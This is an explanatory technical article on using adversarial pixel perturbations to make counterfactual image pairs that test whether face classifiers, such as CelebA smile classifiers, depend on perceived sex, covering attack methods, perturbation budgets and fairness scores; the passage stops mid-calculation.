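# Adversarially perturbed image pairs as a test of whether vision models depend on protected attributes

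## What a counterfactual image pair is meant to test

A smile classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and outputs how likely it is that the person is smiling. Researchers often train such networks on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for smiling, sex, hair and other features. *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement* (Shukla, Srikanth and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.23 between the labels for sex and smiling in CelebA. A network trained on these photographs could therefore gain a little accuracy by using signs of a person's sex to predict whether they are smiling. Its overall accuracy would not show whether it does this. To test for it with a counterfactual image pair, the tester takes a photograph, makes a copy in which only the person's sex differs, and compares the classifier's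 answers for the two images. One way to make the copy is an adversarial attack, a small computed change to the pixels that changes a model's prediction of the person's sex.

In this case, the protected attribute, a characteristic on which the output should not depend, is sex. Race and age are other common ones. (Most of the research literature writes "gender", and the labels usually record how an annotator perceived the person in the picture, as one of two values.) The target task is what the model's developers want it to predict, here the smile. The network has two parts. Its backbone, a long stack of layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a small output layer turns the features into an answer. Several output layers can share one backbone, so a tester can add another that predicts sex from the same features. That added layer and the backbone together make up the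 attribute classifier. The original photograph and the altered copy form the counterfactual pair. The copy is intended to differ from the original only in the protected attribute, and the main dispute about the method is how close it comes to that.

The logic of counterfactual pairs is older than computer vision. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) introduces it with a hiring study by Moss-Racusin and colleagues, who sent university faculty identical applications for a job as laboratory manager, some under the name John and some under the name Jennifer. Faculty favoured John, and since only the name differed, it must account for the gap. A photograph has no separate field for a protected attribute that could be changed in the same way.

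### Why photographs of men and women do not settle the question

The most obvious test, which needs no altered copies, is to run the classifier on a thousand photographs of men and a thousand of women and compare its answers. A difference between the groups may not be due to sex, because the two sets of photographs differ in many other ways.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of test observational, since the tester uses images with whatever mix of features they happen to have. It gives the example of an audit that ran three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa and found significantly more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. Almost no light-skinned woman in those portraits has short hair, so hair length varies with skin colour, and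 either could have caused the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated matched artificial faces that differed in chosen attributes, had people rate each face, and tested two gender classifiers of their own. The results pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair as sources of error, whereas the portraits had pointed to gender and skin colour. Because the classifiers were not the commercial ones, this doesn't establish what caused the commercial systems' errors, but it does show that two reasonable tests can point to different causes.

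The problem is worse outside the face. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the gender label of people in COCO and OpenImages, two standard collections of everyday photographs, after removing more and more of the picture. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other, so guessing scores 50%. The score was 93.4% with the whole COCO picture visible and 70.8% with the person hidden behind a solid rectangle, though the rectangle still shows the person's size and position. A stick-figure pose, rescaled and centred, gave 58.0%, as did the picture's average red, green and blue values alone. Meister and colleagues suspect that the colour result comes from grass, because many of the pictures labelled male show sports fields.

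A network can guess sex from the scene, but this does not prove that the models under test respond to the scene. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. They asked vision-language models, which take images and text together, questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and measured how much more often the answer was yes for men than for women. Then they altered things other than the person's sex and measured again. Weakly blurring the background changed the gap for one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 166% on one benchmark. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed another model's gap by 41%. Changes in lighting, which hardly correlates with gender in most of the four benchmarks, mostly changed the gap by less than 10%. These percentages are relative to the original gap, so a small gap can produce a large percentage, and Hirota and colleagues excluded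 only the cases where the gap was nearly zero. Even so, a gap between men and women that depends this much on the background is poor evidence of how a model responds to sex.

Cropping the picture to the face removes most of the scene, but hair, make-up, head tilt and age stay inside the crop.

### Fairness between groups and fairness to one person

The observational test corresponds to a family of criteria called group fairness, which require prediction rates or error rates to be equal across groups. Three of them recur in work on perturbed pairs. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the model predicts a smile, $Y=1$ when the person really is smiling, and $a$ and $a'$ for the two values of the protected attribute $A$. The difference in demographic parity is the gap in how often the model predicts a smile at all:

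$$\text{DDP} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a')|$$

The difference in equal opportunity looks only at people who are in fact smiling, and measures the gap in how many of them the model catches:

$$\text{DEOp} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a')|$$

The difference in equalized odds adds the corresponding gap among people who are not smiling, that is, in false alarms, and averages the two:

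$$\text{DEO} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a')|$$

For an ordinary smile classifier trained on CelebA, Shukla and colleagues measured a DDP of 0.15, a DEOp of 0.066 and a DEO of 0.088. The DEOp means that the share of real smiles the model caught differed by 6.6 percentage points between men and women. The gap in false alarms depends on how DEO was calculated. It is 11 points if DEO is half the sum of the two gaps, as defined above and in the 2024 paper, but 2.2 points if DEO is the full sum, as defined in Shukla's thesis, which reports the same 0.088. The halved version was probably used, because one entry in the 2024 results has a DEO slightly below its DEOp, which is impossible with a full sum. Because of this factor of two, DEO figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define DEO the same way.

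None of the three numbers measures whether the model uses sex. Demographic parity is the clearest case. Shukla and colleagues describe both sex and smiling as split nearly evenly in CelebA, and for two evenly split labels, a correlation of 0.23 means that the smiling rates of the two sexes differ by about 23 points. A classifier that looked only at mouths and made no mistakes would therefore have a DDP of about 0.23, which is worse than the 0.15 of the real classifier, which does make mistakes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made this objection in general form in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements, since a perfect predictor always satisfies both.

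Those criteria can't always show whether a model depends on a protected attribute. Suppose that more of the men in a test set have beards that hide the corners of the mouth. A classifier that looks only at mouths will miss more of the men's smiles, which raises the DEOp even though the model doesn't use sex itself. Conversely, a model might raise its score for some women and lower it for others because they are women, and the group rates would still balance. All such measures depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, truth and protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues call them oblivious, and proved that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations in which the prediction depends on the attribute in quite different ways, so more photographs will not help. Group metrics are still worth keeping, because people whom a system fails more often have a complaint whatever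 the mechanism, and only the group rates show that disparity.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. The full definition needs a causal model of what else about the person would then have been different, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) points out that somebody has to choose which alternative worlds count. A counterfactual image pair is an attempt to show the model one of these alternatives. The test compares two versions of the same person, so differences between people, such as beards or image backgrounds, don't affect it.

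### Adversarial examples, gradients and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the change is usually too faint to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled a photograph by moving the photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007. On that network's scale, this is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

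Finding the right alteration requires a gradient. A neural network is a long formula that turns pixel values into scores, so a computer can calculate how fast a score would rise or fall if any one pixel value in a picture increased slightly. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is the list of these rates, one for each pixel value. An attack uses this gradient to change the picture while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights.

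The score is often a logit, the raw number that an output layer produces before a standard function converts it to a probability. For a yes-or-no question, a logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88%, and 4 means about 98%. To make an attribute classifier classify a woman's photograph as a man's, the attack has to push the classifier's logit across zero.

Such faint changes suffice because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a simple linear model with $n$ inputs, whose weights have an average size of $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps the attack, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the score changes by more than a thousand times the average weight. Random changes of the same size push the score in both directions and mostly cancel. Real networks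 are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and their attacks worked.

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the tester allows. Most often it limits how much each pixel value can change. Shukla and colleagues used budgets of 0.01 and 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger budget is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The smaller is about a quarter of one step, so saving the copy as an ordinary image file would largely erase the perturbation. Such a budget keeps the copy looking like the original, but it does not directly limit which features inside the network change or by how much.

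### Why researchers turned to attacks

Ideally a tester would have two real photographs that match in everything except the person's sex. Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022), in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, judged it nearly impossible to collect enough such pairs of people shopping. In the examples they show, the probability that a model gave to the word "shopping" varied more with the surroundings than with the shopper's sex. Editing real photographs is feasible for some attributes. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite researchers who recoloured skin but found the approach too laborious to extend to hair length. Image generators can alter almost anything, but they introduce stereotypes of their own. Shukla and colleagues found that one generator gave the female versions of faces darker lipstick and broader smiles, and a broader smile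 makes the copy useless for testing a smile classifier.

An adversarial attack leaves the picture looking the same, which avoids the problems of visible edits. The tester alters the image until the attribute classifier predicts the other sex, then runs the same altered image through the smile classifier. If the smile prediction also changes, the tester suspects that it relied on features that also signal sex. Zhang and colleagues also saw an advantage in following the tested model's own gradients, because the attack should then reach whatever features that model uses to recognise a man or a woman, including ones no human editor would think of.

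That advantage comes with a confounding problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people, not a classifier, label the faces that steered their generator, because a classifier's mistaken associations would have affected the test. An adversarial attack relies on a classifier. If the attribute classifier has learned from CelebA that a smile is weak evidence of sex, the easiest way to change its prediction may be to alter the features for smiling, and the smile classifier's output would then change even if it had never used sex.

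The method was first used to correct imbalanced training data. *Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox* (Zhang and Sang, 2020) reports that women outnumber men by more than 15 to 1 among CelebA faces with arched eyebrows. Zhang and Sang adversarially perturbed photographs of women until a classifier labeled them as men, then added these images to the training set to make up for the shortage of men. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues used the method for measurement, testing vision-language models on about 24,000 image-caption pairs covering 52 activities and 13 occupations. Shukla and colleagues applied it to face classifiers again in 2024, with the attribute classifier and the smile classifier sharing one backbone, and used the altered images mainly to retrain the model. Shukla's 2025 thesis includes that work as a chapter and adds an experiment with age as the protected attribute.

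## How the attack changes the attribute a model sees

Shukla and colleagues call their altered photographs attribute-specific adversarial counterfactuals, or ASACs. To make them for a smile classifier, they first train the classifier in the usual way, with 50 passes through the CelebA photographs. Their standard network is ResNet-18, a small and widely used image model. They then keep the backbone and add a linear layer, which predicts sex from a weighted sum of the same features. Researchers call such a layer a linear probe because it shows what information the features already hold.

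If $h(x)$ is the list of features for an image $x$, the two output layers compute

$$z_{\text{smile}}(x) = w_s \cdot h(x) + b_s, \qquad z_{\text{sex}}(x) = w_a \cdot h(x) + b_a$$

A positive $z_{\text{smile}}$ means the network predicts a smile, and a positive $z_{\text{sex}}$ means it predicts a man. The weights $w_s$ come from the original training, and only $w_a$ and $b_a$ are new.

The attack on a photograph then goes as follows:

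1. Run the photograph through the attribute classifier and compute the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label for the person's sex.
2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, keeping all the network's weights fixed.
3. Move the pixel values a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the result, which means moving any value that has left the allowed range back to the edge of it.
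5. Run the copy through the attribute classifier and check that the predicted sex has flipped.

The smile classifier then receives both images. Shukla writes the condition in the last step as $C(x) \neq C(x_a)$, where $C$ is the attribute classifier and $x_a$ is the copy, but doesn't report how often the attack meets it. The training algorithm in the thesis doesn't check this condition. It ranks all the perturbed images by how badly the smile classifier does on them and uses every one. Omitting the check may do no harm when the aim is to fine-tune a model on ASACs, but it matters more in a test. If the attribute classifier still predicts the original sex for the copy, the two images are not a counterfactual pair even by the method's own definition, and an unchanged smile prediction is no evidence about whether the smile classifier depends on sex.

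### One long step or many short ones

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

$J(x,y)$ is the attribute classifier's loss on image $x$ with true label $y$, and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the full budget $\epsilon$, however little it affects the prediction. If the score were linear in the pixels, no other change within the budget would raise the loss more. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a large step based on the initial gradient can fail to raise the loss.

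Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took short steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\big\}$$

The clipping keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255. With the step size $\alpha$ set to one level on that scale, a budget of 16 levels took 20 steps. On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled everyday images, a single FGSM step with a budget of 2 levels halved a classifier's accuracy. Raising the budget to 32 levels hardly lowered it further. The iterated attack lowered accuracy more than the single step at budgets below 48 levels. Neither version is guaranteed to change the classifier's prediction.

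Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest point that the set allows. When $\mathcal{S}$ limits each pixel value separately, $\Pi$ and the clipping are the same operation. The main practical difference is that PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. The attack library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) accordingly treats the iterated method as PGD without a random start.

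Because PGD starts from a random point, it can produce a different perturbation each time it runs on the same image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it as many as 100,000 times per image, using handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. The final losses were nearly equal, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. If the same holds for faces, one photograph of a woman has many perturbed copies that the attribute classifier labels as a man, and those copies may differ in their effect on the smile prediction. A tester who makes only one copy per photograph can't tell how much the result depends on the random start.

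The change in the attribute also depends on where the attack stops. PGD raises the loss as far as it can within the budget. Nothing in its formula minimizes the perturbation, although Shukla and colleagues describe it as aiming for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Suppose a photograph of a woman has a sex logit of −4, so that the classifier gives a 2% probability of a man, and photographs of men typically score around +4. An attack that stops at the first flip produces a copy with a logit just above 0, which leaves the classifier nearly undecided. An attack that uses the whole budget might reach +15, higher than any real photograph of a man. A tester could instead stop near +4, which would at least match the typical score for photographs of men.

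### What the budget allows

A budget means little without the norm that measures it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value. Every value in the picture may change, but none by more than $\epsilon$. FGSM and the attacks above work under this limit.
- The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows many tiny changes or a few large ones.
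- The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that differ and puts no limit on how much each one changes.

The same perturbation can look small under one norm and large under another. If FGSM moves all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture by 0.01, the $L_2$ norm of the change is about 3.9. Switching 15 values from fully off to fully on gives almost the same $L_2$ norm. Under $L_0$, the FGSM copy is as different from the original as possible, since every pixel has changed. Carlini and Wagner say that none of $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

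Shukla and colleagues mainly used budgets of 0.001 and 0.01, which are 0.255 and 2.55 levels on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also tried 0.03 and 0.05, or 7.65 and 12.75 levels. All four are below the 16 levels that Kurakin and colleagues accepted as noise that viewers would see as small, if they noticed it at all. The pixel scale needs stating because many networks rescale their inputs. In the GoogLeNet example of Goodfellow and colleagues, one level was 0.007, so a budget of 0.01 would be only 1.4 levels.

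An 8-bit file rounds a change of 2.55 levels up to 3, slightly over the budget, and cannot store the smaller change, $\epsilon = 0.001$, at all. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than the precision of its input. If the smile prediction changes at $\epsilon = 0.001$, the tester has learned something about the network, but no user could upload a photograph that causes that change. Checking the flip on the rounded copy avoids this problem.

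### Towards a chosen class or away from the true one

The formulas so far are untargeted: they raise the loss for the true label and leave open which label the classifier gives instead. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen label $t$, so the sign in front of the step changes:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

For an attribute with two values, the two attacks are the same, as *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) notes for gender classification. Making "woman" less likely makes "man" more likely by the same amount. With the usual loss, the gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions, and the minus sign reverses one of them, so both attacks change the image in the same direction.

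When an attribute has more than two values, it matters whether the attack is targeted. Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. In a test for dependence on race, an untargeted attack would move each face to whichever category was easiest to reach, so the average result would mix several comparisons. A tester who wants to know how a model treats Black and white faces has to choose the target category. Shukla avoided this problem for age by dividing people into two groups at 40.

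Even when the attribute has only two values, the tester has to decide what to do with faces that the attribute classifier gets wrong. If it classifies a photograph of a woman as a man, an attack away from the true label, "woman", only makes it more confident in its mistake, and the prediction never flips. An attack away from the predicted label, "man", flips the prediction, but the classifier is then correct about the perturbed copy after being wrong about the original. The simplest option is to leave these faces out and report how many there were.

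### Earlier attacks on facial attributes

Researchers used small perturbations to change the facial attributes that classifiers predict before anyone used the technique to study fairness. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) attacked a separate network for each attribute. It shows a young person whom a classifier labels as old after a small perturbation, and magnifies the pixel changes 50 times to make them visible. In *Facial Attributes* (2018), Rozsa, Günther and colleagues extended the attack to a single network that predicts all 40 attributes in CelebA. They were interested in how stable the classifiers were.

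Their method, the fast flipping attribute algorithm, needs no true label. It moves the score $f_i$ of the chosen attribute towards 0, the point at which the prediction changes:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \nabla_x \tfrac{1}{2} f_i(x)^2$$

The printed formula lacks the minus sign that the description requires. Because the formula has no sign function, pixels that affect the score more are changed more. Rozsa and colleagues doubled the step size until the prediction flipped, then searched between the last two sizes for the smallest one that still flipped it. They also built an iterated version that recomputes the gradient along the way and rounds the final image's pixel values to whole numbers.

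In a test on 1,000 CelebA photographs, the iterated attack flipped 59.7% of the predictions that had been correct when each attribute had its own network, and 73.8% when one network handled all 40 attributes. A flip counted only if the altered copy scored at least 0.95 on a measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. Success varied greatly between attributes. With separate networks, the attack could flip "young" in most photographs but could not flip "wavy hair" in any.

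These figures suggest that any test should report its flip rate. If the attack succeeds on six faces in ten, the results apply only to those six, which may well be the faces the attribute classifier was least certain about. The attack also changed wrong predictions more easily than correct ones. On the combined network it corrected 94.6% of the wrong predictions, so a tester who keeps misclassified faces would overrepresent them among the successful pairs.

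### Why both classifiers share a backbone

An attack on the sex prediction can change the smile prediction because both depend on the same pixels. Write $g_a$ for the gradient of the sex logit with respect to the pixels and $g_s$ for that of the smile logit. When FGSM moves a photograph from "woman" to "man", the two logits change by approximately

$$\Delta z_{\text{sex}} \approx \epsilon \sum_i |g_{a,i}|, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{smile}} \approx \epsilon \sum_i g_{s,i} \, \text{sign}(g_{a,i})$$

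Every term in the sum for sex is positive, so the terms add up, but the terms in the sum for smiling can have either sign. If the two gradients are unrelated, the smiling terms mostly cancel and the smile logit hardly moves. If changes that raise the network's "male" score also tend to lower its "smiling" score, the smiling terms add up and the smile prediction may flip. Shukla and colleagues also show faces whose smile prediction stayed the same however much noise they added.

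This approximation would hold for any two networks, but sharing the backbone makes the result more informative because both gradients then pass through the same features. The attack changes features that the smile classifier computes and that carry information about sex. A separate sex classifier might rely on eyebrows while the smile classifier uses jaw shape. Attacking the eyebrow features would then leave the smile prediction unchanged, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the smile classifier doesn't use signs of sex.

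Two sets of experiments support this reasoning indirectly. Rozsa and colleagues checked which other attributes changed when they flipped one. With a separate network for each attribute, 26% of the copies made to flip "goatee" also flipped "no beard", and most other attributes were unaffected. In a combined network trained on all 40 attributes, the figure was over 70%, and attacks on "young" changed "attractive" more than half the time. But the combined network may simply have learned the correlations between attributes better than the backbone of a smile classifier would, since that backbone trains on smiles alone.

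The other evidence comes from Zhang and Sang, who used perturbed faces as extra training data for 34 prediction tasks on CelebA. With ordinary training, the share of correct predictions differed between men and women by an average of about 16 percentage points per task. Adding faces made by attacking a separate sex classifier reduced the gap only to 15.4 points. When the attacked layer shared the backbone of the network being trained, the gap fell to 12.4 points. Zhang and Sang's explanation is that a network learning its target task soon stops responding to perturbations made for another network's features. However, they also remade the perturbed faces throughout training in the shared-backbone version, so sharing the backbone was not the only difference. A version that shared the backbone but made the faces only once carried more information about the other sex into the network than the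 separate classifier did, but this advantage faded as training went on.

The shared backbone also has a cost. A network trained only on smiles may keep little information about sex other than what the smile itself provides, and the attribute layer then has to rely on the smile. Suppose the backbone computes just two features, $m$ for the mouth and $j$ for the jaw, and the smile layer ignores the jaw:

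$$z_{\text{smile}} = 4m, \qquad z_{\text{sex}} = 3j - m$$

The attribute layer gives the mouth a small negative weight because, in this example, the women in the training data smile more. The shortest change in the two features that raises the sex logit by 4 increases $j$ by 1.2 and lowers $m$ by 0.4. This change lowers the smile logit by 1.6 and the probability of a smile from 73% to 35%. The test would therefore count the smile classifier as dependent on sex, even though it uses only the mouth.

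The attribute layer's accuracy can give some warning that the attack is changing a correlated feature. In CelebA, sex and smiling have a correlation of 0.23 and both labels are split about evenly, so someone who knew only whether each person was smiling could guess their sex correctly about 61.5% of the time. If the attribute layer predicts sex hardly better than that, the attack is probably changing the smile.

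### Holding the target prediction fixed

Zhang and Sang saw the same problem from the side of training. If the perturbation that made a woman with arched eyebrows count as a man also damaged the features for arched eyebrows, the new image would carry the wrong label. They therefore added a second term to the attack:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{x} \Big( \lambda \, L_{\text{bias}}(x, b_{\text{attack}}) + (1-\lambda) \, L_{\text{target}}(x, t) \Big)$$

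The first term lowers the loss for the chosen sex, $b_{\text{attack}}$. The second keeps the loss low for the correct target label $t$, here "arched eyebrows", and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attack searches for a perturbation that changes the predicted sex without changing the predicted eyebrows. This makes sense for training data because the image goes into the training set with its old eyebrow label and a new label for sex.

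In a test, the second term would remove the evidence, because it penalises the change in the target prediction that the tester is looking for. Suppose the smile layer in the two-feature example now gives a more masculine jaw a negative weight, so that $z_{\text{smile}} = 4m - 2j$. The plain attack increases $j$ by 1.2 and lowers $m$ by 0.4, which reduces the smile logit by 4 and exposes the dependence. With the added term, the attack can instead increase $j$ by 1.6 and $m$ by 0.8. The sex logit still rises by 4, but the smile logit doesn't change because the slightly bigger smile offsets the more masculine jaw, so a classifier that gives men lower smile scores would pass the test.

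Such a compensating change will usually be available, because the attack can adjust 150,528 pixel values and has to control only two logits. A test with the added term therefore checks whether some perturbation can flip the predicted sex without changing the smile prediction, and such a perturbation will nearly always exist. The plain attack, which ASACs use, errs in the other direction, since it can make a classifier that relies on the mouth appear to depend on sex.

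### What the tester needs, and what is possible without the weights

The tester needs the model's weights to compute the gradients, and photographs labeled for the protected attribute to fit the attribute layer. Shukla and colleagues list both requirements as limitations. They studied only sex because of the labels in their two datasets. CelebA has no race labels and its age labels split 78 to 22, while Labeled Faces in the Wild records race as several separate labels. For vision-language models, a tester can attack the model's prediction of a masked word such as "man" or "woman" instead of adding a layer.

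Commercial systems rarely disclose their weights, so one option is to make the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, but *Gender Privacy* (2018) warns that an image made to fool one gender classifier may not fool another.

Privacy researchers have worked on this problem because they want to hide a person's sex from software they have never seen. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs a rebuilt version of it. It is trained so that a gender classifier fails on the rebuilt image but a face matcher still recognises the person. On one set of faces, the altered images reduced the accuracy of IntraFace, a gender classifier not used in the training, to close to chance. *Gender Privacy* combined several such networks to reach more unseen classifiers, and *FlowSAN*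 (2019) ran them one after another. These methods suit their purpose, but a counterfactual pair needs the classifier to consistently predict the other sex, which is a stronger result than chance-level accuracy.

The same reservation applies to *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models* (2022). It trains a generator to perturb images so that a second network can no longer predict the protected attribute from the deployed model's features. On commercial face-analysis services, the perturbations improved demographic parity by 19.5% and equalized odds by 61.9%, while reducing accuracy by less than 1.7%. This suggests perturbations can influence systems whose weights are secret, but the paper presents that result as a side product because the method assumes access to the deployed model. The perturbation also hides the attribute, so the perturbed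 copy shows how the model behaves when a person's sex is hard to detect.

An attack can also query the model repeatedly and use its outputs to guide the search. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* does this for a gender classifier. With fewer than 5,000 queries, it produced copies that were closer to the original than those of a norm-limited attack. But it searches among images made by a generator, which reintroduces the risk of stereotyped edits that ASACs were meant to avoid.

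A more basic problem with querying is that it requires a model that reports the attribute under attack, and a commercial smile detector reports only smiles. The tester would have to create the perturbed copy by querying a separate gender classifier, then send it to the smile detector. If the smile prediction changed, the detector would have responded to a perturbation that fools the gender classifier, but the tester could not check whether the detector's own features now indicated a different sex.

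## How dependence is scored from the change in output

The smile classifier produces two outputs for each counterfactual pair, and the tester has to turn the differences into a score. Several scores are in use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) sets out most of them. Its altered images came from an image generator that gradually added or removed make-up, beards and other visible features, but the same formulas apply to adversarial pairs.

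### Flips, signed changes and absolute changes

Let $x_i$ be one of $N$ photographs, $x_i'$ its altered copy, $f$ the classifier's probability of a smile, and $\hat{y}$ its yes-or-no answer. Three of the scores are averages over the pairs:

$$\text{flip share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i') \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{mean signed change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(f(x_i') - f(x_i)\big)$$

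$$\text{mean absolute change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|f(x_i') - f(x_i)\big|$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The flip share is the easiest of the three to explain, but it depends heavily on how many photographs lie near the classifier's threshold. If a perturbation lowers every smile logit by 0.2, the answer flips only for photographs that started with a smile probability between 50% and 55%. A test set full of broad grins would give a flip share near zero for the same classifier. The flip share also doesn't show the direction of the changes. If 6% of the photographs change from "smiling" to "not smiling" and another 6% change the other way, the flip share is 12%, although the number classified as "smiling" is the same as before. Denton and colleagues therefore counted the two kinds of flip separately.

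Denton and colleagues' main score was the mean signed change in the classifier's output, which they called score sensitivity. Changes in opposite directions cancel in this mean. If the output rises by 20 points for half the faces and falls by 20 points for the other half, the score is zero. Their statement that the score will be close to zero only if the classifier does not respond to the difference between the two images is therefore too strong. The mean absolute change would detect these opposing changes. They mention it in a footnote as a useful measure, but one less relevant to the systematic bias they were looking for, because it counts every change in the output, whatever the cause.

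With adversarial pairs, the signed score can also cancel by accident. Suppose the classifier scores men lower. Turning "woman" into "man" then lowers the smile logit $z$ and turning "man" into "woman" raises it, so a test set with both kinds of photograph averages out to nothing. The tester has to compute the mean change for each direction and subtract:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\overline{\Delta z}_{\,\text{woman}\to\text{man}} - \overline{\Delta z}_{\,\text{man}\to\text{woman}}\Big)$$

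In this version, the subtraction also removes effects that any noise would have. If any noise lowers the network's smiling score, for example, both averages fall by a similar amount.

A fourth option is to plot the change in output against the strength of the alteration. Denton and colleagues did this for their edited faces and found that the average smile score changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit. Among faces whose smile probability started between 0.3 and 0.7, the changes were larger and differed more between attributes. Part of this comes from converting logits to probabilities, since lowering the logit by 0.2 takes a 50% prediction down to 45%, but a 98% prediction only to 97.6%. Scoring the change in logits avoids this effect.

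For adversarial pairs, the horizontal axis of the curve is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. A curve is more informative than a score at one budget, particularly if it also marks where the predicted sex flips. Budgets to the left of that mark are too small to produce a counterfactual pair, and those far to the right may overshoot real photographs of men. (For vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues used a ratio of probabilities instead of a difference.)

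### What the change measures in a linear model

A linear model makes it possible to calculate exactly what these scores respond to. Let the sex logit be $a \cdot x$ and the smile logit $t \cdot x$, where $x$ is the list of pixel values and $a$ and $t$ are lists of weights. The attack that raises the sex logit most for a given $L_2$ length $\epsilon$ moves the image straight along $a$:

$$\delta = \epsilon \frac{a}{\|a\|}$$

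The sex logit rises by $a \cdot \delta = \epsilon\|a\|$. The smile logit changes by

$$t \cdot \delta = \epsilon \, \frac{t \cdot a}{\|a\|} = \epsilon \, \|t\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of weights. If they point the same way, attacking the sex prediction is as effective against the smile prediction as attacking it directly. At a right angle, the smile logit does not move.

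Only $\cos\theta$ describes the relation between the two predictions. The factor $\|t\|$ measures how strongly the smile logit responds to pixel changes in general, and it differs between classifiers. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* showed that some attribute classifiers are far easier to flip than others. The flip share can therefore understate dependence on sex in a classifier that is hard to flip and overstate it in one that is easy to flip. To correct for this, the tester can attack the smile prediction directly with the same budget and divide the logit change from the sex attack by the logit change from this direct attack. In the linear model, the direct attack moves the logit by $\epsilon\|t\|$, so the result is $\cos\theta$, which can be compared between classifiers.

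The formula also shows exactly how the shared backbone confounds the test. The angle between $a$ and $t$ is the same whichever of the two the tester attacks. A smile classifier that relies on signs of sex can produce the same $\cos\theta$ as an attribute layer that relies on the smile, so no score computed from the size of the change can distinguish the two cases.

### A case with three pixels

Take a picture with three pixel values, attribute weights $a = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and target weights $t = (1, 1, -1)$. The fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon = 0.2$ moves each pixel by 0.2 in the direction that raises the sex logit, so the perturbation is $(0.2, -0.2, 0.2)$. The two logits change by

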